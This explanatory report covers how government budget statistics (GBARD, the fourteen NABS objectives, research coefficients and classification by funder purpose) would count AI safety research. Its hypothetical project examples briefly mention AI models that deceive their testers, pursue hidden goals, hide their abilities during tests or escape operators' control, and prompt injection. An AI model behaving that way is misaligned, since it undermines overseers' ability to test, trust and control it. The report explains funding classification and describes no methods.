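# Where AI safety research falls in OECD statistics on government research budgets

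## What do government research budget statistics measure?

Governments fund research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) through research councils, ministries and public laboratories. Official statistics on research budgets do not show how much they spend on it. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, compile these statistics under common rules. Statisticians sort the money into fourteen categories by the public purpose for which a government budgets it, such as health, energy or defence. None of the categories is specific to AI safety research, or even to AI. The totals normally include grants for AI safety research, but under these broader purposes and combined with much other spending.

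### What GBARD is and who compiles it

Government budget allocations for research and development (GBARD) measure the money that governments set aside in their budgets for research and development (R&D). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guidelines for research statistics, contains the rules for compiling them. Compilers identify each budget item that may support R&D, then measure or estimate how much of it is R&D. Budget-based figures entered the manual in its third edition. Until the 2015 revision, they were called government budget appropriations or outlays for R&D (GBAORD), and some tables still use that abbreviation.

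*Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD)* (2023), published by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, stresses that GBARD figures are budget provisions, not actual expenditure. If a parliament votes 50 million for an AI testing programme and the programme spends only 35 million by the end of the year, GBARD will normally show 50 million.

Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) include money for almost any recipient, including government laboratories, universities, companies, non-profit bodies and research organisations abroad. They exclude tax relief, which is a large omission where companies do the research. The OECD's *Research and development*, a chapter of a 2026 report on public finances, reports that direct allocations averaged 0.7% of GDP across OECD countries in 2022, or 0.9% with tax relief included. For business R&D alone, tax relief made up close to 56%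 of all government support in 2023. If a company claims a research tax credit for work on making its models safer, that public money does not appear in GBARD.

National authorities compile government research budget statistics. Statistics Austria (2026), for instance, reviews the research-relevant lines of the federal budget and presents the results by objective and ministry. Statistics Finland's *Government R&D funding in the state budget 2025* reports a total of €2,883.4 million and a rise of around 93% in defence research funding in a year. EU members send their figures to Eurostat, which takes those for the United States, Japan and South Korea from the OECD's database. The OECD publishes its own totals in *Main Science and Technology Indicators*.

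The OECD intends GBARD to provide timely totals and a consistent picture of how governments distribute their research budgets among objectives. EU law supports the first aim by setting earlier deadlines for GBARD than for surveys of research performers. Under the regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2020), member states must send provisional GBARD figures within six months of the end of the year and final figures within twelve. For the surveys, the first totals are due within ten months and the final ones within eighteen.

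### Asking the funder or asking the performer

Government support for research can also be measured by surveying the performers (the laboratories, universities and firms that do the work) about how much they spent on research and where the money came from. The OECD prefers this method for a country's total R&D, as it accurately measures the research that took place. GBARD uses funders' budgets instead because the surveys are slow and a laboratory cannot always tell which policy aim a ministry had in mind when it funded the work.

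An example in the manual shows how much the budget measure and the performer survey can differ. A central government gives its universities a block grant of 100 units, allocating 30 by criteria of scientific and research excellence and 70 by student numbers and teaching costs. The universities may be free to spend all 100 as they like, and they put 40 into research one year and 20 in another. The budget measure may be 30 in both years, because the government intended 30 for research, while the performer survey gives 40 and then 20. Reporting 100 would be wrong because it would overstate the support the government intended.

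Suppose that in the year when the figure is 40, a computer science department uses five units to study why language models confidently make false statements. The government did not decide to fund that work, so the budget measure stays at 30 whether or not the department does it. A survey of research performers would include the five units, but only as an unlabelled part of university research.

Other factors widen the gap between government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) and the government-funded R&D spending that performers report. GBARD includes the profits and overheads in research contracts, as well as payments to performers abroad. Fiscal years and calendar years may not match. Some of the money that parliaments vote for research never reaches the organisations that carry it out.

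Funders and performers can also disagree about the purpose of research. Eurostat explains that national offices classify programmes by the funder's intentions when it commits the money, not by the projects' actual content. International reporting includes only the funder's main purpose. If a health ministry funds research to improve skin cancer diagnosis, and the team spends most of its time training a diagnostic AI to flag uncertain results, the project still counts as health research in GBARD.

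Performer surveys don't make up for this, at least in Europe, even though performers know the content of their research. Under the regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, a breakdown of performers' spending by objective is optional and covers only research that government bodies carry out themselves. It excludes universities and companies, which probably do most AI research.

### The fourteen objectives

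Each item in GBARD goes under one socio-economic objective, the public purpose for which the government budgets the money. The fourteen numbered objectives, called chapters, come from Eurostat's Nomenclature for the Analysis and Comparison of Scientific Programmes and Budgets (NABS), and the OECD uses the same ones. NABS dates from 1969, and its last revision, NABS 2007, predates the current wave of AI. Some countries classify their budgets differently and convert the results before reporting them.

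| Chapter | Objective | Chapter | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration and exploitation of the Earth | 8 | Agriculture |
| 2 | Environment | 9 | Education |
| 3 | Exploration and exploitation of space | 10 | Culture, recreation, religion and mass media |
| 4 | Transport, telecommunication and other infrastructures | 11 | Political and social systems, structures and processes |
| 5 | Energy | 12 | General advancement of knowledge, from general university funds |
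| 6 | Industrial production and technology | 13 | General advancement of knowledge, from other sources |
| 7 | Health | 14 | Defence |

Chapters 12 and 13 both cover "general advancement of knowledge", which is hardly a purpose in the way that health is. General university funds are block grants from government to universities, like the grant of 100 units above, and universities spend part of them on research of their own choosing. All research that these grants pay for goes to chapter 12, even where much of it would fit under health or energy. The OECD acknowledges that this is a convention, which countries adopted because suitable data were hard to get. Chapter 13 covers the remaining research money that compilers cannot attribute to an objective.

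The OECD recommends splitting chapter 12 by field of research so that it doesn't become "a large, uninformative item", and it recommends the same for chapter 13. A field of research is the discipline of the work, not its purpose. The top level has six fields: natural sciences, engineering, medical sciences, agricultural sciences, social sciences, and humanities and the arts. A study of how soldiers can keep control of an autonomous drone might be classified as engineering by field and defence by objective. The six fields are very coarse, and EU countries can leave out the subdivisions.

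Eurostat has at times wanted to know about technologies that cut across the chapters. The quality report by Statistics Iceland (2025), which follows a standard form, has rows for three "special categories": biotechnology, nanotechnology and security. AI is absent. Iceland marks all three as not available, and it leaves blank the space where a country could add categories of its own. (Parts of the Icelandic report describe the budget of Croatia, apparently through copying, so it is better evidence about the form than about Iceland.)

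### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is research whose main aim is to prevent harm from AI systems or to make them reliable, understandable and controllable. This is not an official definition in R&D statistics, and some people reasonably use a narrower or broader one.

AI safety research in the narrow sense covers the dangers that advanced AI systems pose by their own behaviour, for instance by deceiving the people who test them or escaping their control. Hardly anyone would deny that this includes a project that trains a language model to pursue a hidden goal and then checks whether outside examiners can discover it. In the broad sense, the term covers any research that makes AI dependable in use, such as a project that measures how often a driver-assistance system misses pedestrians in fog.

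The choice between the broad and narrow readings affects both the size of the total and where AI safety research appears in the statistics. A transport ministry that paid for the pedestrian project would presumably count it as transport research. The hidden-goal project concerns AI itself rather than any sector, and AI has no chapter. Under the broad reading, AI safety research would therefore be spread across many chapters. Under the narrow reading, the total is smaller, and where it is counted probably depends a good deal on who paid.

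"Main aim" is also ambiguous. Research that gets a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a funder could honestly give either as the grant's main aim. Because GBARD classifies funding by the funder's intentions, that choice can affect where the grant is counted.

### How much money, and for what

EU governments budgeted an estimated €130.2 billion for R&D in 2025, or 0.69% of GDP, according to Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* (2026). That was 2.4% more than in 2024 and 60.5% more than in 2015. The average was €288.9 per inhabitant, with €917.2 in Luxembourg and €18.8 in Romania. Total R&D spending in the EU, including by businesses, was €403.1 billion in 2024, according to Eurostat data cited in *Eurostat* (2025), a notice on the Austrian research portal era.gv.at. Government budget allocations that year were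 a little under a third of that total, but the comparison is rough because allocations are planned spending and the total is actual spending.

Eurostat also broke down the 2025 total by objective. *Research and development* (Fabbri, 2026) and the Cyprus Mail report the same five largest shares. Each euro amount below is the share multiplied by the total.

| Objective | Share of EU GBARD, 2025 | Approximate amount |
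|---|---|---|
| General advancement of knowledge, from general university funds | 37.3% | €48.6 billion |
| General advancement of knowledge, from other sources | 18.4% | €24.0 billion |
| Industrial production and technology | 9.5% | €12.4 billion |
| Health | 6.7% | €8.7 billion |
| Defence | 5.8% | €7.6 billion |
| The other nine objectives together | 22.3% | €29.0 billion |

More than half of the money, about €72.5 billion, is in the two chapters that are not tied to a particular purpose. If EU governments together started an AI safety programme of €100 million a year and all of it was counted in chapter 13, it would make up 0.4% of that chapter and less than 0.1% of GBARD. The chapter's share of the total would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and any other change in research policy could easily cause a shift of that size.

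The statistics are good for showing large changes of priority in a purpose that has its own chapter. Defence's share of EU GBARD, for example, was 2.3% in 2020 and 3.9% in 2021 by Eurostat's earlier count, and it reached 5.8% in 2025.

The OECD's figures, which allow for inflation, point the same way. GBARD in the OECD area fell by 4.1% in real terms in 2024, the OECD (2026) reports, after a rise of 0.7% the year before. The fall was larger than the OECD had first expected. Most objectives lost money:

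| Objective | Real change in the OECD area, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Energy and environment | −8.0% |
| Defence | +1.2% |
| General university funds | +2.1% |
| All GBARD | −4.1% |

The drop in energy and environment budgets followed several years of strong growth. Defence budgets grew much faster than the average in some places, by 11.5% in the EU and 17.9% in Japan. General university funds rose by 2.1%, but universities decide how to spend these grants, so they could have done more research on AI safety, less, or none.

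More recent figures for the whole OECD area are scarce. By March 2026, only nine member countries had submitted official and comparable budgets for 2025, and in those nine GBARD had fallen by over 5% in real terms. The OECD first promised a more complete assessment of 2025 for September 2026, but has since postponed the full analysis to March 2027. If a government launched an AI safety programme in January 2025, its funding would therefore take more than two years to appear in that analysis, and would be included in a chapter's total without being identified separately.

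## Which of the fourteen objectives could hold AI research?

AI has no chapter of its own, so compilers have to put AI research under the existing ones. Each chapter has a short official description that lists research it covers and sometimes research it excludes. Eurostat's *Comparison between NABS 2007 and NABS 1992* (2008) gives all fourteen descriptions, and none contains the words "artificial intelligence", "software" or "safety". Most of the OECD's own descriptions, in the *Frascati Manual*, closely match Eurostat's, but a few differ in ways that matter for classifying AI research.

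### Computing as a field of knowledge

Computing appears by name only in chapters 12 and 13, which cover the general advancement of knowledge. Eurostat divides both chapters into the six broad fields of research. "Computer and information sciences" falls under natural sciences (12.1 and 13.1), "information engineering" under engineering (12.2 and 13.2), and ethics under humanities (12.6 and 13.6).

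AI safety research can fall under several of these fields, even within one university. Suppose a university's block grant funds four researchers who work on it. A computer scientist traces how a language model does arithmetic, which belongs in 12.1. An engineer designs a circuit that cuts the power to a robot when its software fails, which probably belongs in 12.2. A psychologist studies why people believe a chatbot's wrong answers, which belongs in 12.5, social sciences, a field that also covers law and political science. A philosopher asks whether an AI system may ever lie to its user, which belongs in 12.6. Their work is then spread across four of the chapter's six subdivisions and is a tiny part of the total in each.

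If a research council paid for the same projects with separate grants, each grant could go in the subdivision of chapter 13 that matches its field. A grant to a computer science department seems to fit 13.1, because Eurostat's description of the chapter only lists the fields. But the OECD reserves the chapter for money without a more specific objective, so the compiler would first have to check whether the council had one. If the council wanted to help national companies sell AI that customers trust, the grant might belong in chapter 6, industrial production and technology.

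### Is software an industrial product?

Chapter 6 covers research on improving industrial production and technology, and on industrial products and the processes for making them. Eurostat adds economic efficiency and competitiveness, the recycling of waste, and "all manufactures" in codes 10 to 33 of NACE Rev. 2, the EU's classification of economic activities.

NACE codes 10 to 33 do not include software. The entry for computer programming, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *NACE Class 62.01*, covers writing, modifying, testing and supporting software, and puts the publishing of packaged software in class 58.29. Switzerland's counterpart of NACE has the same arrangement, with software publishing in division 58, telecommunications in 61 and information technology in 62 (Swiss Federal Statistical Office, *J Information and Communication*).

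In a newer version of NACE, class 62.10 explicitly covers the development of machine learning and artificial intelligence applications, along with cybersecurity applications and video games (*Explanatory notes NACE Rev. 2.1*). This class is still outside manufacturing, so updating the reference in chapter 6 from Rev. 2 to Rev. 2.1 would not bring AI software into the range. The boundary can look odd in practice, since the range includes installing a mainframe computer (code 33.20) but not writing the programs that run on it.

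Suppose a government innovation agency pays a start-up to protect its customer-service chatbot against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the chatbot reads. The project doesn't belong in chapter 6 on a narrow reading, because the start-up manufactures nothing, but it does on a broad one. Eurostat introduces the manufacturing codes with "this chapter also includes", so they may add to the general description without limiting it. A chatbot that resists attacks would also make the start-up more competitive.

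The OECD's description leaves the matter open. It omits the NACE codes, so a compiler who works from the *Frascati Manual* has no reason to limit the objective to manufacturing. But it also omits competitiveness, so the classification depends only on whether a chatbot is an "industrial product". National offices may adopt Eurostat's text instead. Statistics Austria's *Nomenclature for the Analysis and comparison of Scientific programmes and Budget (NABS)*, for example, repeats the NACE codes without any note on software.

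The broad reading is probably better, partly for historical reasons discussed below. Its drawback is that almost any research that helps a company could count as research on competitiveness. One careful compiler could put the chatbot project in chapter 6 and another could put it in chapter 13.

Hardware is easier to classify. If the agency paid for a tamper-proof chip that records how much computing power a company uses to train a model, chapter 6 would fit because the chip would be a manufactured product. The chapter excludes products that form an integral part of another objective, so a chip for a military drone would belong in defence, and one for controlling a power station would belong in energy.

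### Chapters for particular uses of AI

Most of the other chapters can hold AI research when the AI has a particular use. Chapter 4, for example, covers transport systems, telecommunication systems, construction, land use and water supply. Research on whether a self-driving bus can detect cyclists would fit under transport systems, and research on whether an AI system can keep a mobile network running after a storm would fit under telecommunication systems.

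It is less clear whether an online chatbot counts as a telecommunication system. Eurostat doesn't define the term in its description of chapter 4. In the *Explanatory notes NACE Rev. 2.1*, telecommunication means transmitting content "without being involved in its creation or alteration". A language model creates content, so it would fall outside that definition. Compilers don't have to apply NACE to chapter 4, but it is a reasonable guide to what the word normally means in official statistics.

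Chapter 7, health, includes medical treatment, hospital care, public health monitoring, and public health legislation and regulations. It could therefore hold studies of how often a diagnostic system misses tumours, how regulators should approve medical software that keeps changing after its release, and whether long conversations with chatbots worsen delusions.

Robot safety is a less obvious candidate for chapter 7, health. In its description of chapter 11, Eurostat assigns research on preventing industrial accidents to health instead. If a labour ministry paid engineers to stop warehouse robots from hitting workers, the project could therefore count as health research.

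Chapter 11, political and social systems, structures and processes, is the natural place for research on how AI affects society and how governments should respond. Its description includes public administration, economic policy, social change and the social aspects of the organisation of work. A study of how a government could license powerful AI models would fit under public administration. The description also mentions discrimination in an item on gender-related studies, so research on hiring software that rejects qualified women would fit. It also covers consumer protection, which could include research on shopping assistants that steer people towards expensive products.

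One item in chapter 11 covers methods of providing social assistance after "sudden changes (natural, technological or social)". It would include a study of income support for translators who lose their work to AI. A study of how to keep an AI system from escaping its operators' control would not qualify, even if it might prevent a sudden change, because the research has to be about the assistance.

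Chapters 9 and 10 can hold some research on the social effects of AI. Chapter 9 covers education, including teaching methods, and could hold a project on unreliable AI tutors. A project on fake news videos could go in chapter 10, which includes research on the media.

Chapter 14 covers research for military purposes. Testing whether an autonomous drone aborts its mission when ordered to clearly belongs there. Eurostat also includes basic research that defence ministries finance, while the OECD says only that the chapter *may* include it. Both assign civil research that defence ministries finance, such as research on meteorology, telecommunications or health, to the relevant civil chapters.

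These rules are hard to apply to general work on AI. A defence ministry might pay mathematicians to prove that a neural network's output always stays within set limits. The proof could be as useful for a hospital's drug pump as for a missile. The grant is basic research and belongs in defence under Eurostat's description. A compiler who follows the OECD could instead classify it as civil research and put it in chapter 13.

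Several chapters cover protection from particular dangers, such as pollution, radioactivity and natural hazards in chapter 2, and disease and accidents at work in chapter 7. No chapter covers protection from dangerous technology in general. This matters most for AI safety in the narrow sense. If a research council funds a project on catching models that deceive their testers, and the project's only aim is to prevent harm from AI, no chapter with a specific purpose is a good match, which leaves chapter 13.

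### The computing lines in the 1992 list

The list used to be more detailed. Since 1969 it has gone through four revisions, in 1975, 1983, 1992 and 2007. The 1992 version, which the Czech Statistical Office's *Government Budget Appropriations or Outlays for R&D by Socio-Economic Objectives (GBAORD)* sets out in full, had thirteen chapters and 102 sub-chapters, some with finer lines below them. The 2007 version has fourteen chapters and only twelve sub-chapters, all in chapters 12 and 13. Several of the lines that disappeared were relevant to AI:

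| Line in the 1992 list | Place in the 2007 list |
|---|---|
| 10.0 Mathematics and computer sciences, from general university funds | Part of 12.1, natural sciences |
| 11.0 Mathematics and computer sciences, non-oriented research | Part of 13.1, natural sciences |
| 7.6 Electronic and related industries | Part of chapter 6, under manufacturing |
| 7.6.3 Software development | Not named; presumably part of chapter 6, with the rest of 7.6 |
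| 2.5 Telecommunication systems | Part of chapter 4 |
| 8.7 Social change, social processes and social conflicts | Part of chapter 11 |

The line for software development supports the broad reading of chapter 6. In the 1992 list, this line (7.6.3) was part of industrial production. Eurostat's conversion table moves lines 7.2 to 7.12 into the new chapter 6, under the heading "Manufacturing". Eurostat says it kept the chapter's old content and linked it to NACE Rev. 2. These two steps conflict for software, because the old content includes it but the NACE codes don't. A country that had always counted software under industry and wanted to keep its figures comparable over time would have had good reason to continue.

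Eurostat gives five aims for the 2007 revision of the list: to reflect recent changes in national research budgets, match other classifications where possible, simplify the structure, make the chapters closer to one another in size, and let users compare new data with old. Eurostat began the work with several countries in 2003 and 2004, after a survey of users. A small task force of countries took it up at the end of 2005, the OECD's experts discussed it in Berlin in early summer 2006, and national representatives agreed on the final structure that November.

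Computing lost the line it shared with mathematics because Eurostat wanted to match other classifications. Eurostat took the six subdivisions of chapters 12 and 13 from an international list of fields of science, replacing the ten in the 1992 version. Engineering, medicine, agriculture, the social sciences and the humanities each kept a line. The other five (mathematics and computing, physics, chemistry, biology and the earth sciences) merged into a single line for natural sciences. Eurostat's account gives no reason specific to computing.

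Making the chapters closer in size had limited success. Eurostat split the old chapter on social structures into three, which became chapters 9, 10 and 11. But chapters 12 and 13 still hold more than half of EU GBARD. (The old numbering has also survived in one place. In its description of chapter 3, the OECD still sends military space research to objective 13, which was the number for defence in 1992.)

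The old computing lines covered all of mathematics and computer science, so they could have given a useful upper limit on non-oriented AI research, but they would not have shown spending on AI or AI safety separately. If a country had reported 80 million for mathematics and computer sciences in line 11.0, its non-oriented computer science research, including any on AI, would have come to at most that amount. Today the corresponding limit is the whole of natural sciences in 13.1, which also includes particle physics and marine biology.

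It is unclear how many countries ever reported budgets by sub-chapter. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 753/2004* (2004) required EU members to divide their research budgets by chapter, starting with the 2004 figures, but made the sub-chapters optional. Two later Commission documents, *Rapport de la Commission au Conseil et au Parlement européen* (2007) and *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)184* (2011), describe the R&D data that countries sent voluntarily as incomplete. Both refer to voluntary R&D data in general, and neither gives the number of countries that reported at that level.

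Eurostat's table for 1980 to 2007 had rows for mathematics and computer sciences and for software development. AllThatStats' *GBARD by socioeconomic objectives (NABS 1992) (1980-2007)* reproduces the table's structure, which also lists 34 countries, but doesn't show which of them sent figures for those rows. Eurostat tried to balance what users wanted against the data that countries could supply, which would make sense if many of the old rows had gaps. The revision may therefore have removed less information about computing than a comparison of the two lists suggests.

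### Five kinds of safety work

The table below shows which chapters could hold five kinds of AI safety research, based on the chapters' official descriptions. Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers, and robustness research tests whether a system still works in unfamiliar conditions. Military assurance checks that a military system does what its commanders intend. Research on standards develops agreed tests and requirements for AI systems.

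When research could fall under several chapters, the funder's main purpose determines which one applies. All five kinds of research could fall under chapter 12 if a university pays for them from its block grant. Chapter 13 could cover every kind except military assurance, which has a clear objective of its own.

| Kind of research | Example | Chapters with a specific purpose | Subdivisions of chapters 12 and 13 |
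|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Tracing why a language model invents a court case | 6, if the aim is a better product; 14, if a defence ministry funds it as basic research | Natural sciences (12.1, 13.1); engineering (12.2, 13.2) |
| Robustness of medical AI | Testing a diagnostic system on images from a new type of scanner | 7; 6, if the aim is to help manufacturers of medical devices | Natural sciences (12.1, 13.1); engineering (12.2, 13.2); medical sciences (12.3, 13.3) |
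| Military assurance | Checking that a drone can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier | 14 | Natural sciences (12.1); engineering (12.2) |
| Social effects | Measuring whether chatbots change how people vote | 11; 10 for effects on the media; 9 for effects on education; 7 for effects on health | Social sciences (12.5, 13.5); humanities (12.6, 13.6) |
| Standards | Developing a common test of how often AI agents exceed their instructions | 6 for industry; 11 for public administration or consumer protection; 4 for transport or telecommunications; 7 for medical products | Natural sciences (12.1, 13.1); engineering (12.2, 13.2); social sciences, including law (12.5, 13.5) |

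## How does a budget item get into the statistics and receive its objective?

A compiler usually starts from a line in a budget, seldom from a single grant for AI safety research. The line gives the name of an agency, a sum of money and perhaps a sentence on its purpose. The compiler has to work out how much of that money is for research, remove anything the rules exclude, and decide which objective the rest serves. Each decision can change how much AI safety research the statistics include and which chapter it appears in.

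### How much of an item is research?

Eurostat (2026), following the *Frascati Manual*, defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order ...", which includes devising new applications of existing knowledge. GBARD covers basic research, applied research and experimental development without separating them. The name of a budget item is a poor guide to whether it is R&D. The OECD advises particular care with items described as "science and technology activities", "development contracts" or the "purchase of prototypes", which may include much that isn't research.

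An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, is a typical mixed case. Suppose one has a budget of 100 million. It spends 60 million on research, such as finding new ways to detect whether a model hides its abilities during tests, and 40 million on routine testing, advice to ministers and administration. Routine testing does not count as research because it gives the government information about a particular model but adds little to the stock of knowledge. To include only the research, the compiler multiplies the budget by a coefficient, the share of a mixed item that counts as research. Here the coefficient is 0.6, so 60 million enters GBARD.

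Part of the institute's administration may also count as research. Suppose the 40 million consists of 20 million for routine testing, 10 million for advice and 10 million for administration. Surveys of research performers include the wages of support staff, such as administrators and security guards, in the cost of research. Research makes up 60 of the 90 million that the institute spends on everything except administration, so two thirds of the administration, or 6.7 million, arguably belongs to research as well. The OECD wants coefficients to agree with these surveys as far as possible, which would favour 66.7 million over 60 million.

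A different rule applies if the institute gives its research money to outside teams as grants. In principle, GBARD should then exclude the cost of writing the call for proposals, choosing the winners and monitoring their projects, but the OECD accepts that compilers can't always separate these costs at the budget stage. If the institute spent all 10 million of its administration budget on running grants, one country could report 60 million and another 70 million for identical institutes.

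Compilers collect their information in different ways. In Denmark, the finance ministry collects most of the data and checks the figures from the state budget, according to Statistics Denmark's *Government budget allocations for research and development*. Finland sends a questionnaire to about 47 public bodies and also analyses the text of the budget, according to Statistics Finland's 2025 report to Eurostat.

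Austria derives many of its coefficients from its survey of research performers. If the latest survey shows how much federal research money an institution received, Statistics Austria (2023) proposes a coefficient that gives that amount when applied to the institution's budget line. The finance ministry mostly uses that coefficient for later budgets until the next survey, two years later. For the block grants to universities, the coefficient was exactly 50%.

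With this method, the budget figures closely match what performers report receiving. Austria's GBARD for 2021 was €3.270 billion, of which €100 million went abroad. Performers in Austria reported receiving €3.217 billion from the federal government, about 101% of the remaining €3.170 billion. But Statistics Austria points out that the match is partly due to the coefficients. The match is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right.

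Coefficients can also go out of date, which matters for a young institute whose duties are changing. If parliament raised the AI safety institute's budget from 100 to 150 million to pay for more routine testing, an unchanged coefficient of 0.6 would put 90 million into GBARD, although the institute would still spend only 60 million on research. Statistics Austria revises its coefficients when new survey results arrive, sometimes more than a year after the budget year ends. Until then, the statistics would wrongly show a 50% rise in research at the institute.

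The figures also depend on which version of the budget a country uses. The OECD distinguishes seven stages, from the first forecasts to the final payments. It suggests using the budget that parliament first approves for preliminary figures, and the budget as amended during the year for final ones. Some countries do otherwise. Austria takes its final figures from the budget column that records actual results, so if an AI safety programme spent less than planned, its figure would fall in the Austrian data but not in the data of a country that followed the OECD's suggestion.

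GBARD counts a multi-year programme in the years in which the government budgets the money, even if the research happens in other years. A three-year AI safety programme of 90 million would appear as 30 million a year if parliament budgeted it in equal annual amounts, or as 90 million in the first year and nothing afterwards if parliament put it all in the first budget.

### Money that the rules leave out

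Tax relief is the largest of several omissions. Another is research that public laboratories do for outside customers. Under what the OECD calls the net principle, a compiler subtracts any part of a laboratory's budget that those customers are expected to pay. In the OECD's example, a government research institute has a gross budget of 10 million, including 3 million for externally financed contract research, so only 7 million counts.

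Whether the 3 million appears elsewhere depends on the customer. If a transport ministry paid an AI safety institute 3 million to study how self-driving lorries fail, the money would already be in the ministry's budget and would probably count as transport research. If a company paid for a study of its own model, the money would rightly be left out of GBARD, because no government provided it.

The form in which a government supports a company also matters. Grants and research contracts count in full. Shares do not count, because the government receives an asset in return. Loans count only to the extent that the government expects not to get the money back, and then only if the amount is significant and the budget accounts for it. Suppose a government wants to help a start-up build software that monitors AI agents, and provides 5 million in one of these ways:

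| Form of support worth 5 million | Amount in GBARD |
|---|---|
| Research grant | 5 million |
| Contract for research services | 5 million |
| Purchase of shares in the start-up | 0 |
| Loan of which the government expects to lose 1 million | 1 million |
| Tax credit for research | 0 |
| Purchase of the finished software, with no separate research component in the budget | 0 |

GBARD also excludes all general-purpose funding except block grants to universities. It therefore leaves out general-purpose grants to non-profit organisations, which do some AI safety research. If a government gave a non-profit institute 5 million to use as it liked, none of the money would count, even if the institute spent it all on AI safety research. The full amount would count if the grant were specifically for research.

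GBARD includes equipment, which can distort a small series. For example, a government might build a computing centre for AI safety researchers at a cost of 30 million. The OECD recommends counting the 30 million when the government budgets for the construction, and counting the running costs each year, minus users' fees. If the centre cost 5 million a year to run and took 2 million in fees, its contribution to GBARD would drop from 30 million to 3 million once it opened, and someone who saw only the totals might think the government had lost interest.

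### Research funded by the EU

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, can also fund AI safety research. The GBARD of EU members largely excludes this money, both when governments pay it in and when researchers receive it.

Members pay for the programme through their contributions to the EU's general budget. The OECD tells compilers to exclude these general contributions unless a defined part is specifically for R&D. This is sensible, since the money may equally well go to farm subsidies. Money that comes back as a research grant isn't in the national budget. Statistics Finland treats direct EU funding of research institutes as external funding and leaves it out.

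If Horizon Europe gave €6 million to universities in Helsinki, Vienna and Lisbon for a joint project on models that deceive their testers, the grant would add nothing to Finnish, Austrian or Portuguese GBARD. Surveys of research performers would count it, but not as government funding. AllThatStats' *GERD by sector of performance and source of funds* lists the European Commission under "Rest of the world", alongside foreign companies and international organisations, so a Finnish university would report its share as money from abroad.

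The grant would presumably also be missing from Eurostat's total for EU governments. Eurostat adds up national data to get its EU totals for research spending. If it does the same for GBARD, as seems likely, the €130.2 billion for 2025 is the sum of 27 national figures and excludes the Commission's own research budget. The OECD's figures have the same gap because, as the OECD notes in its database of national methods, countries compile GBARD for both organisations under the same rules.

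A government's contributions to international organisations count if those organisations are solely or mainly concerned with research. Finland, for example, includes its membership fees for the particle physics laboratory CERN and the European Space Agency. If several governments founded a joint laboratory for AI safety, their fees would count too. So would money that a national ministry added to a joint European project from its own budget.

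The rule may also treat EU members and non-members differently. Countries outside the EU, such as Norway, can pay to take part in Horizon Europe. Their payments look like contributions to an international research programme, which the OECD includes in GBARD. A member's payment is part of its general contribution to the EU, which the OECD excludes. A member and a non-member could therefore support the same AI safety project through Horizon Europe, with only the non-member's money counted in GBARD.

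### Purpose before content

Once the compiler knows how much research money a budget item contains, they must assign the item an objective. The OECD considers basing this choice on either the content of the research, meaning the knowledge it draws on and produces, or its purpose, meaning what the funder wants from it.

The OECD illustrates the difference with a project to develop fuel cells that would supply the military with power in remote and hostile places. The defence ministry pays for all of it. The project's content is engineering and relates to energy, but its primary objective, the funder's main purpose, is defence, so it belongs in chapter 14.

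Research on reliable machine learning is classified the same way. A defence ministry might pay a university 4 million to make image recognition dependable in smoke, so that a drone doesn't mistake civilians for soldiers. The work would count as defence even if the researchers regarded it as ordinary computer science and published the results in computer science journals. If a transport ministry paid the same team to do much the same work so that cars could recognise pedestrians in fog, it would count as transport.

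Who funds a project is good but not conclusive evidence of its purpose. A defence ministry's project on whether an AI system gives safe advice to cancer patients is civil research, so it would fall under health.

Many projects have several purposes. The OECD gives the example of an aircraft that a government develops mainly for military reasons, but also to encourage exports and perhaps to help civil aviation. National databases can record all these purposes, but if a government paid for a more reliable autopilot for the same three reasons, its international figures would count the whole amount as defence. GBARD doesn't divide money between purposes, even where the second is almost as important as the first. (The United States starts from its own budget functions, so its figures can depart from this rule.)

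Besides the practical point that performers may not know the funder's aim, the OECD prefers to classify research by purpose because it considers the primary objective more fundamental for documenting what governments want from research. This suits a parliament that wants to compare its spending on defence and health. If research were classified by content, the military fuel cells would count as energy research and make a country's energy policy look more ambitious than it was.

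This choice makes spending on a particular technology hard to track. Someone adding up a government's spending on fuel cells would miss the military project if they looked under energy, and if they looked under defence they would find it mixed with research on tanks and submarines. AI spending is harder to track than fuel cell spending because so many ministries have a use for AI. As more of them fund work on making their own systems reliable, the money will probably spread over more chapters, even if the researchers are all working on similar problems.

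The International Energy Agency, which is linked to the OECD, runs a separate data collection on energy research, development and demonstration, with its own branch for hydrogen and fuel cells. The collection is broader than chapter 5 and includes demonstration projects and state-owned companies. The OECD mentions no such collection for AI in its rules for GBARD. Classifying GBARD by content instead of purpose would not provide separate AI data either, because the fourteen chapters would still have no heading for AI.

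### Coding a project, a programme or an institution

A compiler can assign an objective to a single project, a programme of related projects or a whole institution. The OECD recommends the level that most accurately reflects the funder's objectives, but adds that the choice depends on what is practical. A national budget may give only the total for a research council, which later distributes the money among hundreds of teams. The council's own accounts would show more detail, but the compiler may not have time to study them.

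The level can decide the fate of a small project. Take a research council with a budget of 500 million. It runs a programme of 40 million on AI for manufacturers, and within the programme it funds a 3 million project on stopping AI-controlled robot arms from injuring workers. The 3 million could go to three different chapters:

| What the compiler codes | Likely chapter for the 3 million | Reason |
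|---|---|---|
| The council (500 million) | 13, general advancement of knowledge from other sources | The council funds research of all kinds |
| The programme (40 million) | 6, industrial production and technology | The programme is meant to help manufacturers |
| The project (3 million) | 7, health | The project is meant to prevent industrial accidents |

Project-level coding is the most accurate, because someone has at least considered what the project is for. With institution-level coding, nobody looks at the project, and its money gets the same objective as the rest of the institution's budget. An AI safety project inside a large health agency would count as health research, and one inside a space agency would count as space research.

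Statistics Finland reports that it assigns objectives to whole institutions, while Statistics Iceland reports assigning them to individual projects. (The Icelandic entry may be another that came from the Croatian text.) Both classify by purpose and report no difficulty doing so. Finland may find this easy because coding a few dozen institutions involves fewer difficult decisions than coding thousands of projects.

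Coding whole institutions has one advantage for a specialised body such as an AI safety institute, because all 60 million of its research would stay in one chapter. Project-level coding might divide it among health, defence and public administration. Readers still could not identify the institute from the chapter total in the international tables, but Finland publishes figures for individual organisations on its national website, where they could look up an AI safety institute by name.

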